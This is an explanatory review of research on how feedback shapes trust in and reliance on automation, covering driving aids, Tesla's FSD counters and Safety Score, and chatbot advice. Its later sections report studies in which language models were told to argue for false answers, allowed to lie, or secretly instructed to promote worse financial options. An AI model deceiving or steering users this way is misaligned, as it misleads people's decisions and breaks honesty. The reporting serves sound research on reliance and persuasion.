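In both Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment and Holland and colleagues', behaviour changed but trust ratings did not. Patton also found a weak link between trust and reliance when averaging correlations from earlier studies. The average correlation between people's stated trust in automation and their dependence on it was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in how much people used automation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from as few as six people.

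Trust was more closely related to how often people checked on the automation. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31). Trust may therefore affect how closely people supervise a system even if it has little effect on whether they follow its advice.

Trust ratings can be more sensitive than behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased people's use of the automation. This is the reverse of what Holland and colleagues found. Ratings also changed readily in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, who asked about trust after every result.

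The timing of the change might explain some of this. Wiczorek and Meyer's students rated the two aids very differently after practising with them, and Holland and Neyedli's participants gave higher ratings if their aid had started out perfect. People may form an opinion of an aid early and then be reluctant to revise their rating, even as they keep adjusting their behaviour. Yang and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation less well because its participants revised their ratings throughout, though asking for a rating after every result may have encouraged this.

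An employer who judged feedback by a trust survey could therefore miss its benefits. With Wiczorek and Meyer's better aid, the survey would have shown trust scores of 3.3 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, while correct decisions rose from 84% to 89%.

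## Does feedback improve judgement and reliance in driving?

Drivers steer and adjust their speed continuously, and at most moments there is no single right answer, only safer and riskier ways to drive. Their choices are therefore harder to check than those of a product inspector, who makes one decision at a time that someone can check against the product. Good driving systems also fail rarely, so a driver can go for weeks without seeing where a system goes wrong. Even taking over teaches the driver little, because a driver who brakes when the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist will never know whether the car was about to brake too. An inspector who overrules an aid can find out later which of them was right.

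### Who is driving

What a driver needs to know depends on how much of the driving the car does. The industry describes this with a scale from SAE International, an engineering body:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time and takes over when necessary |
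| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Can stop watching, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain areas or conditions, with no human backup | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible, not how good the car is. Tesla stresses this in *Article 39*, its case to European regulators for approving Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD can steer, change lanes and handle junctions, but Tesla designed it as a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) contrasts FSD with Waymo's driverless cars, which operate at Level 4 within mapped areas.

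George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a simulator to compare two ways for a driver and a car to divide the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver continuously corrects the car. In traded control, one of them steers at a time. In the simulator, the driver took over by turning the wheel with more than a slight force, and the car gradually resumed steering about a second after the driver let go.

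### Telling drivers how well they operated the car

Level 2 and Level 3 driving automation can feel the same to a driver, because the car steers and controls its speed in both. Drivers who try to switch on Level 3 but get Level 2 may stop watching the road, even though Level 2 still requires them to watch it. Drivers therefore need to know whether they have operated the system correctly, but they may not notice their own mistakes.

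Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Them How They Did*, tested whether feedback would make drivers' judgements more realistic. They put 55 BMW employees in a moving simulator built around a BMW 5 Series console. The drivers heard recorded instructions to switch between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Each driver made all six possible changes five times in a drive of about an hour.

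An experimenter scored every change on a five-point scale. Pressing a wrong button or trying to switch on Level 3 before it was available counted as an error, and drifting badly out of the lane led to a poor score. The experimenter told 27 of the drivers their score after each change and gave the other 28 no feedback. All the drivers then rated how easy or difficult the change had been, from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult").

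Feedback had no overall effect on these ratings, or on how long drivers took to make the changes. However, its effect on the ratings varied significantly with the type of change:

| Change | Ratings from drivers who received feedback |
|---|---|
| Manual or Level 2 to Level 3 | Tended to be harder |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | Tended to be harder |
| Manual to Level 2 | Tended to be easier |
| Level 2 or Level 3 to manual | No different; both groups found it very easy |

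Forster and colleagues conclude that feedback made drivers more cautious in their ratings of some changes between automation levels. They found the opposite for the change from manual driving to Level 2, which they attribute to an early difference in how well the two groups performed it. But they also noticed an early difference between the groups in one of the changes to Level 3, and they attribute that result to feedback. If chance differences between the groups explain the Level 2 result, they may also explain part of the Level 3 result.

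More cautious ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. The analysis compared the two groups' average ratings, so it can't show whether drivers who had made mistakes became more aware of them while those who had made none stayed confident. A driver who hears a score from an experimenter might give a more modest rating out of politeness.

Drivers heard which category their performance fell into, but usually not what they had done wrong. Only those who failed to change levels heard how to do it. This lack of detail may explain why feedback did not make drivers faster. The drivers also changed levels when told to, so the experiment provides evidence about their judgement of the task but not about when they would choose to rely on the car.

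### When the car's warnings don't match the road

Feedback can also show drivers how well the car is handling a situation. In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated Level 4 car with a strip of coloured lights around the cabin. Green meant everything was normal, orange meant the car had detected a possible problem it could manage, and red meant the driver had to take over. Like Seppelt's displays for cruise control, the lights showed the car's current state rather than its past performance.

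The 61 drivers spent 35 minutes on a simulated motorway and could do whatever they liked while the car drove. At one point the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres. This happened one minute into the drive for some drivers and near the end for the others. In between, the car dealt well with roadworks, a slow truck and a deer crossing the road.

Manchon and colleagues also varied whether the lights were accurate. Half of the drivers saw accurate lights throughout. The other half saw the lights turn orange four times when nothing was there, and stay green when the car slowed down for the truck and the deer.

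Trust ratings did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate lights. The timing of the zigzag had a clearer effect. Trust fell sharply whether the zigzag came early or late, but drivers who experienced it early regained some trust by the next rating, six minutes later. Their trust then rose no further, even though the car handled everything else well. Among drivers with accurate lights, those who experienced the zigzag late rated their trust an average of 7.65 points higher (out of 100) than those who experienced it early.

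Drivers did notice the false alerts. When the lights turned orange for no reason, drivers rated their understanding of the car 16 to 25 points lower than in normal driving. They also looked at the road more and at their tablets and phones less. As in Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task, feedback changed people's behaviour without a detectable effect on their trust. But drivers also watched the road more when the car slowed while the lights stayed green, so they were evidently reacting to the car's movements as well as the lights.

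Manchon and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on how well the car drives. That fits their results, but false alerts may have done little harm because drivers did not recognise them as false. In interviews afterwards, drivers often said they had understood a false alert, for example because they assumed the car had detected something they had missed. The experiment could also have overlooked a moderate effect, because with about 30 drivers in each half, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

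The lights also left out the most useful information, which is what the stretches of road that cause trouble have in common. An orange light warns about only one stretch. Most drivers didn't know why the car had zigzagged, and were surprised to learn that it needed lane markings to steer. Someone who knew this could watch for worn markings on the next road.

### Feedback on speed and following distance

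The speedometer already gives drivers of ordinary cars continuous feedback on their speed. Picco and colleagues tested whether a display that was more prominent, or that did more to interpret the speed for the driver, would improve manual driving. Participants drove the same 11-kilometre route four times, once without the display and once with each of its three versions (number, thumb and instruction). The table gives the averages for the 27 drivers in the analysis.

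| | No display | Number | Thumb | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 67.7 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Time above the speed limit | 22.1% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| Time less than 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead | 19.7% | 23.2% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| Time driving fast enough for a thumbs down | 8.2% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Time driving close enough for a thumbs down | 6.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 3.5% |

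Average speed and average following distance did not differ significantly, but the time drivers spent above the speed limit did (p = 0.011). Drivers who saw only the number spent four percentage points more of their time above the limit than they did without the display (p = 0.033). Picco and colleagues suggest that the number may have made them feel safer.

Instructions worked best, but the evidence for them is weak. Drivers spent significantly less time above the limit with instructions than they did on average across all four drives, but the drive with the number, which was the worst, raised that average. Compared with no display, instructions reduced time above the limit by two points, which was not significant.

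The thresholds may have weakened the feedback, because the thumb did not turn down until drivers were well over the limit or very close to the vehicle ahead. A driver doing 83 km/h in an 80 zone could see a thumbs up while the researchers counted them as speeding. According to the averages in the table, drivers saw a thumbs up for about three-quarters of the time they spent above the limit, and also for about three-quarters of the time they spent less than two seconds behind another vehicle. The instruction display showed "no change needed" for a similar share. By the display's thresholds, drivers did somewhat better with thumbs and instructions than without, but the differences were not significant.

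Picco and colleagues instead think that most speeding comes from motivation, not from a lack of information, because drivers reported little difficulty in judging their speed or distance. They cite an on-road experiment in which feedback alone worked no better than no intervention, while small payments for keeping to the limit worked with or without feedback. In a Dutch trial of pay-as-you-drive insurance, young drivers slowed down when they were offered both feedback and a financial reward, although most never logged in to see the feedback.

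This resembles the finding that people often keep working by hand after learning that an aid is better. Drivers also found the speed display least acceptable when it told them what to do. Its average acceptability score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70 when it showed the number, 60 when it showed a thumb and 52 when it gave instructions. Some drivers said they were better than the car at deciding how to drive.

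Drivers who use automation may have more to learn from feedback. A speedometer shows them their speed, but no gauge shows how often the steering assistant makes mistakes or how well they supervise it.

### The help drivers want and the credit they take

Drivers may ask for the wrong kind of help if they misjudge their own skills. Researchers at Purdue University had 21 people drive for about half an hour on a simulated rural road with several hazards. The most difficult was a deer that walked out from behind a parked truck. Afterwards, the researchers asked the drivers what help they would want from a car in such situations, and compared their answers with how they had braked and steered when the deer appeared.

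About 43% of the drivers wanted the car to help only with braking, and about a quarter wanted help with both braking and steering. Two wanted no help. One of them had avoided the deer comfortably, but the other was the only driver to hit it. Two drivers who wanted help only with braking had turned the wheel unusually sharply, which suggests they could also have used help with steering. Two others wanted help they didn't seem to need.

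The researchers described these cases without testing them statistically. They had no fixed standard for needing help, and judged each driver mainly by comparison with the others. A sharp turn of the wheel may also have saved a driver from a collision. Still, the driver who hit the deer wanted no help when interviewed afterwards, even though the collision was unmistakable feedback. Perhaps the driver blamed bad luck or the simulator, or preferred to stay in control anyway.

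Assistance can also make it harder for drivers to judge themselves. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021), researchers in Tokyo helped 19 drivers brake in a simulator without telling them. The participants drove at about 60 km/h until another car cut in front of them and suddenly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the simulator began braking for them a tenth of a second later, whereas people in pilot tests took about seven-tenths of a second to brake.

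After each trial, the participants rated their driving and their control over the car's speed on seven-point scales. They rated their own driving higher when the car had helped them (p = 0.026), but rated their control about the same (p = 0.89). In the seconds after the assistance ended, they did in fact keep a steadier speed than in trials without it, though not a significantly steadier distance. The car had helped to produce this improvement, but the participants credited it to themselves.

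The participants didn't know about the assistance, so they had no reason to credit it. Drivers who switch on a system themselves might be less easily misled. The experiment also involved only young men and interventions of at most four seconds. Even so, it suggests that a joint score could reinforce a mistake drivers are already inclined to make. A driver told only that the car had kept a steady speed would have more reason to feel skilful, even if the system had done the braking.

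Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. TechSpot reports that Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, estimates that he uses Tesla's driver assistance about 95% of the time. Uber's app scores drivers on behaviours such as braking and acceleration, and Hashimi's score rose from 70% to 98% with the software. The new score is hardly evidence that he drives better by hand, though his passengers may well have had smoother rides.

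### Scores while a person and a car share the driving

Researchers could test whether feedback improves reliance on a driving system by showing some drivers an objective score while they use the system and showing others no score. No published experiment appears to have done this with a driver and a car steering together, though some simulator research comes close.

In an experiment analysed with US Army funding, 16 people had to follow another vehicle at a safe distance and stay in their lane while a screen showed their running score. They started each drive with 500 points and lost two for each lapse in position, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. They could switch the automation on and off at any time. One version controlled only the car's speed, and the other also steered. Each version had a more reliable and a less reliable form.

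Drivers used the more reliable automation much more often. By the end of a drive, they had kept the reliable speed control on for 77% of the time and the unreliable one on for 43%. For the version that also steered, the figures were 68% and 32%. But during roughly the first 50 seconds, they used the unreliable systems slightly more, which suggests that they tried each system before deciding how much to use it.

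People who learn from a score should behave this way, but every driver saw the score, so they may have learned from something else, such as seeing the car drift out of its lane. The score fell whether the driver or the automation made the mistake, so drivers had to work out which was responsible. The two lowest-scoring drivers kept the unreliable full automation on for 55% of the time, compared with 19% for the three highest-scoring. The lowest scorers may not have noticed how badly the automation was doing, or may have known that they would do no better. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because there were so few drivers and they were grouped by their scores.

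When the driver and the car steer together, the driver also gets information through their hands. George and colleagues asked 24 people to overtake traffic on a simulated rural road with an automated car that controlled its own speed. On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. After each drive, participants rated statements about the car, including one about whether it had understood their intentions.

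In the study by George and colleagues, the more the driver and the car pulled the wheel in different directions, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. A car that resists a dangerous swerve can feel much like one that resists a necessary swerve, so drivers who judge the car by how much it opposes them could lose trust in it when it is correcting their mistakes. George and colleagues did not give drivers an objective score, but one that showed which partner had steered more safely during such conflicts might prevent this loss of trust. The car would need a reliable way to determine which partner had been right.

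Showing drivers that a car is reliable may also make them less aware of their surroundings. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) described an automated car's reliability to 30 people before each drive in a simulator. The car's suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. At the end of each drive, participants had seven seconds to decide whether the car should brake or continue through a junction. People with the more reliable car trusted it more but were less aware of the situation around them.

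The car's actual reliability changed along with the description, so the loss of awareness can't be attributed to the description alone. That loss may not matter if the car is always right, but at Level 2 the driver's main job is to notice the rare error, and a record of success could make them worse at it.

### Tesla's counters and streaks

Tesla has introduced this kind of record on a large scale. In 2025 it gave owners statistics on how far they had driven with FSD and by hand. An app announced in April 2026 shows FSD use as a bar chart and counts "streaks" of consecutive days on which the owner used FSD, according to BusinessGhana's *Tesla adds streaks other stats*. It also lets owners subscribe to FSD in one tap. Feder (2026), in *Tesla FSD Streaks Feature Gamifies Self-Driving Software*, wrote that this turns FSD use into a game.

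In May 2026 Tesla added a live count of the miles driven since the last intervention, along with the owner's longest run. According to Tesla Oracle (2026), a Tesla news site, the count resets to zero when the driver takes the steering wheel, presses the brake, or presses the accelerator to get out of a dangerous situation. In the release notes, Tesla described what the counter shows but gave no reason for adding it.

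A streak of days rewards drivers for using FSD regularly, perhaps even when they would rather drive by hand because of heavy rain. The mileage count rewards them for not taking over, and neither streak measures how well the car drove.

Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, objected to the counter as soon as it appeared. Cook wrote that it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary" and urged drivers not to make a bad decision for the sake of a streak.

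A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a driver takes over when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the car will crash if left alone, L is how bad the crash would be, and c is the nuisance of taking over. If the driver values the crash at $10,000 and the nuisance at $1, they will take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 10,000. If they would also pay $9 to keep a streak going, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. They will tolerate ten times as much risk, or wait until the danger looks ten times as likely. A long streak could also lower their estimate of p, which would delay them further.

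With a more realistic penalty for a serious crash, the threshold would be extremely low either way, and a careful driver would give up any streak to avoid one. The model is more worrying for drivers who think the likely damage is a scraped wheel, or who are too sure that the car will cope.

Delay can also come from inattention. Electrek (2026) notes that driving 2,000 miles without needing to intervene means watching a car handle everything for 30 to 40 hours. It cites research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation hands back control. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels between 130 and 215 metres in that time. Electrek also warns that this danger grows as FSD improves without becoming fully autonomous. Inattention would be a problem even without a counter, but a counter gives drivers another reason to expect that nothing will happen.

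Some Tesla owners have driven very long distances without intervening. Richman (2026), in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, wrote about David Moss, a lidar salesman from Washington with a Model 3. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉车主FSD连续零干预行驶超4万公里创纪录* (2026) that the car displayed a full-screen celebration when Moss reached 25,000 miles. Such records are weak evidence of what other drivers can expect, because reporters pick out the longest of a great many runs. If a car needed help once every 5,000 miles on average, about one in 150 runs of 25,000 miles would still need none.

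The counter could also help drivers who distrust FSD. They may take over unnecessarily, and a sudden takeover can create its own risks. If seeing a long run without interventions reassures these drivers, the counter could reduce disuse. But it would also reassure drivers who already trust the car too much.

No published study appears to have measured the counter's effect on when drivers take over, how closely they watch the road, or how often they crash. A fall in interventions after its introduction would not show whether the counter helped, since drivers could be making fewer unnecessary takeovers or more late ones, and Tesla was improving the software at the same time. Tesla could test the counter by hiding it from a random group of owners and comparing how quickly the two groups responded when the car made a mistake. The update that introduced the counter also added a prompt for drivers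 to select a reason after they take over, which could help separate necessary interventions from the rest.

### Full marks for miles the software drives

Tesla also gives drivers a *Safety Score*, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers up to 30 days. Tesla presents the score as a way for drivers to see how they drive and get feedback on it, which should lead them to drive more safely and might make their insurance cheaper.

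Version 3.0 starts with the miles that people drive themselves. The car measures hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, speeding, late-night driving and driving without a seat belt. From these it predicts the number of collisions per million miles, using a formula that Tesla fitted to over 26.5 billion miles of data, and then calculates

manual score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions per million miles.

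A driver with no recorded faults has a predicted rate of 0.33 and a score of 100. The score that Tesla displays on the app's main screen then adds the miles driven with FSD, which all count as 100:

combined score = F × 100 + (1 − F) × manual score,

where F is the share of miles driven with FSD.

Someone with a manual score of 70 can therefore reach 85 by letting FSD drive half of their miles, and 98.5 by letting it drive 95%. To reach 85 by driving better, they would have to reduce their predicted collision rate by about 31%. Drivers with lower manual scores also gain more from using FSD. Each additional percentage point of miles with FSD adds 0.4 points for someone with a manual score of 60 and 0.05 points for someone with a score of 95.

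Tesla could defend giving every FSD mile a score of 100 as encouraging the safer choice. In *Article 39*, it reports that cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. But Tesla cautions that these comparisons do not establish cause, because it could not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day. If people switch FSD off in difficult conditions, manual driving will look more dangerous than it is. Tesla also attributes FSD's safety partly to drivers who pay attention and take over when necessary. The low collision rate therefore depends on both FSD and the driver, but drivers score 100 for every FSD mile however well they supervise.

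The score does partly reflect supervision, through a penalty for "forced disengagement", which Tesla advises drivers to avoid by watching the road and keeping their hands on the wheel. One unit of this penalty raises the predicted collision rate by 18%, which would lower an otherwise perfect manual score from 100 to 96.6. But the penalty applies to the manual part of the score, so it counts for less the more time someone spends supervising FSD. For a driver who uses FSD for 95% of their miles, it would lower the combined score by less than 0.2 points.

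The score avoids one possible problem with the mileage counter, because Tesla leaves out the first five seconds after a driver switches FSD off. A driver who takes over and brakes hard in that time does not lose points for it.

A combined score makes some sense for setting insurance prices, because an insurer pays for collisions whoever was driving. It is less useful as feedback, because a driver whose score rises from 70 to 98.5 may only have switched on the software more often. If the score lowers their premium, it is also a financial incentive, and financial incentives affected driving more than feedback did in the experiments that Picco and colleagues cite. As with the counter, there appears to be no published measurement of how the 100-point rule affects drivers' use or supervision of FSD.

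Tesla already calculates the manual score separately, so drivers could use it to judge their own driving. A supervision score would also be useful, showing how much of the time the driver watched the road while FSD was on. The car's cabin camera already monitors this to give warnings.

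## Can people judge language-model advice without feedback?

A driver can see when a car drifts out of its lane, but people often can't tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, because they mostly ask about things they don't already know. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text.

People may also learn late, or never, whether the advice they followed was good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that people who follow a chatbot's advice on money, diet or careers may wait a long time for the result. Even then, a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice, and a question about history or a quarrel between friends may never be settled. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that such advice did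 not improve people's well-being. The researchers could compare people who received advice with others who only chatted about their hobbies, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice at home has no such comparison.

Language models can also argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

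People may even fail to notice that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions, some of them with wrong AI advice, and could say that they didn't know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%.

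### Four conversations and a test

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how good a chatbot's advice is. In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it goes down). The students got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

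The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

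In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had been unsure about (the average confidence was 21%). In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same without ever seeing the correct answers. The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record in the opening conversations | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
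|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser that had always been right significantly more often than the one that had always been wrong (p = 0.005). Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. The gap in how often students followed the two advisers was significantly larger with feedback than without it (p = 0.027).

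Even with feedback, most students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some would have changed their answers anyway, because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate this as

chance of switching = (1 − c)/2,

where c is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This comes to about 40% for the test questions, and 61% is significantly higher.

Whether 61% was unreasonable depends on what students believed beforehand. A student with no idea how accurate the adviser was should put its accuracy at about 17% after four errors, and reject its advice. But a student who had expected it to be right 90% of the time, and was as sure of this as if they had already seen ten of its answers, would still put its accuracy at 64% after the four errors. That student could sensibly prefer the adviser's answer to a near-guess of their own.

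Students who received feedback also learned that their own confident answers were right only half the time. This was because the researchers had chosen opening questions that each student had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. Learning this may have made students rely more on the adviser, regardless of how accurate it was.

The students' answers to the test question were no more accurate after the conversation (47%) than before it (51%). This isn't evidence against feedback, because the researchers made the adviser right on this question for about half the students in every group, so its record no longer predicted whether it was right. The experiment shows that people with feedback respond to an adviser's record, but it can't show how much they would gain by doing so.

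Among students without feedback, those whose adviser had always been right rated how often it had been wrong at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups rated it at 4.0. The students' opinions of the adviser thus differed slightly between groups, but their behaviour did not. In the inspection experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, by contrast, feedback changed behaviour but not trust ratings.

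### Arguing against what people already know

Jones and colleagues ran Experiments 1 and 2 at different times, so the two sets of students may have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, they randomly assigned 420 students to work with or without feedback. They also made the adviser's task harder by having it argue against the correct answer in which each student had been most confident, at 95% on average. Any student who adopted the adviser's answer therefore made a mistake.

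About half of the students had conversations as before. The others saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many students adopted the wrong answer.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
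| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Jones and colleagues quote the four conversation figures in their abstract without saying that they come only from Experiment 3. In Experiment 2, students who received no feedback adopted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time when they were unsure of their own.

In conversations with feedback, the adviser's record again had a large effect (p < 0.001). Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, so there is no good evidence that students preferred the worse adviser.

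Feedback made students less likely to accept a wrong answer from an adviser with a bad record, but more likely to accept one from an adviser with a good record. Averaged across the two groups, feedback did not protect students, who adopted the wrong answer about 44% of the time with it and 43% without it. Trusting an adviser that has been right four times is usually sensible, but people who do so can be misled if it then starts giving wrong answers.

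Conversations were more persuasive than hints, with 42% of students adopting the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But the adviser's record affected how many students adopted the answer in both cases, and this effect did not differ significantly between them. Students may therefore have learned how often the adviser was right much as they would with an alarm, without conversation creating any special bond.

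### Chatbots compared with people

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. GPT-5 advised 140 of them, and other participants advised another 123. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the advisers were right in either all or half of the opening conversations.

Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In the final conversation, 90% of people adopted the AI's answer if the AI had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures, 51% and 45%, did not differ significantly.

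This doesn't mean that people trust chatbots more than human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject and had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. People may have given the human advisers little credit for being right because their explanations were poor.

### Reliance that starts high

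Jones and colleagues found that when GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, 83% adopted its answer. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser more as it proved reliable. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. Among people whose adviser had been right only half the time, it fell to 55%. They conclude that people lose trust in language models through experience more than they gain it.

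The evidence that trust does not grow is less clear than the evidence that it falls. The adviser was right more often in the first conversations than in the final ones, and right answers are easier to defend, which could have hidden a rise in trust. When the researchers compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised adoption from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). They had not planned this comparison, and a similar analysis using more of the data gave a weaker result.

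If people rely heavily on a chatbot from the start, a lack of feedback harms them most when its advice is poor, because they have no reason to stop following it. They lose little by never seeing a good chatbot's track record.

Advice can also raise people's confidence without any evidence that the advice is good. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans for events, and those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

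### Mistakes or deception

With feedback, people could tell that an adviser was often wrong but not why. After Experiment 1, students rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. That adviser, GPT-4.5, could have answered the questions correctly, but the researchers had told it to give wrong answers.

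Seeing the correct answer shows only that the adviser was wrong, not whether it made an honest mistake or had a hidden aim. The difference matters for later decisions, because an adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may be safe to ask about something else, while one with a hidden aim may be most misleading on questions that affect that aim.

An AI adviser's hidden aims are also hard to detect when the question has no simple right answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called one of these advisers helpful, and 79% called the other helpful.

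### What people can notice for themselves

People have some ability to judge an answer without feedback. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments and found that people resisted false answers better when they were confident of the truth. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI adviser was only about one percentage point more successful when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points.

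People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly at first, but they were no harder to persuade.

Resisting false answers did not make people warier of the adviser. In Experiments 2 and 3, students without feedback were less likely to accept false answers than true ones in the opening conversations, but by the final conversation they were as likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

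Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could sometimes judge advice without feedback. One cue is how often the adviser agrees with answers the person is confident in. If someone's confident answers are right 90% of the time, an adviser that is always right will agree with 90% of them, and one that is always wrong will agree with 10%. Jones and colleagues removed this cue by choosing opening questions so that every adviser agreed with the student exactly half the time. People may therefore judge advice better in everyday life than in this experiment when they know the subject well.

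People cannot learn much about a chatbot's accuracy from how often it agrees with them if they are often confidently wrong, or if the chatbot tends to agree with whatever they say.

### How far these results apply

Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard and did not pay participants for correct answers. Most participants were students at one American university. They had five short conversations in a single session, whereas many people use the same chatbot for months.

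The advisers also differed from ordinary chatbots, which are not instructed to defend false answers and are rarely wrong every time. Accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones. Four results are enough to distinguish an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, but real differences are usually smaller. Distinguishing an adviser that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes about 200 results from each.

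OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model used in the first three experiments. In 8% of conversations in Experiment 3, GPT-4.5 conceded that the other answer was right, which sharply reduced the number of people it persuaded. Its successor, GPT-5, never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had also dropped some of the questions for which a false answer was hardest to defend. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for other models, and more persistent models could be more persuasive.

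### Feedback on an AI system's predictions

In an earlier pair of experiments, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tested feedback with an AI system that could not argue. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Participants estimated how likely each of 12 couples was to want a second date, based on the same kind of speed-dating data that Yin and colleagues used. They then saw the prediction of a machine-learning model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their estimates.

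In half of the conditions, people received outcome feedback, so they learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date. The researchers also varied the explanation of the model. Some people saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model in general, some saw a chart of the factors behind each prediction, and others saw neither.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

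weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(model's prediction − first estimate).

Someone who moves their estimate from 30% to 50% when the model predicts 70% gives its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means they move past the model's prediction, and a negative weight means they move away from it.

Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects, most of which were not significant. Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance, reducing errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the Mechanical Turk experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the Prolific one.

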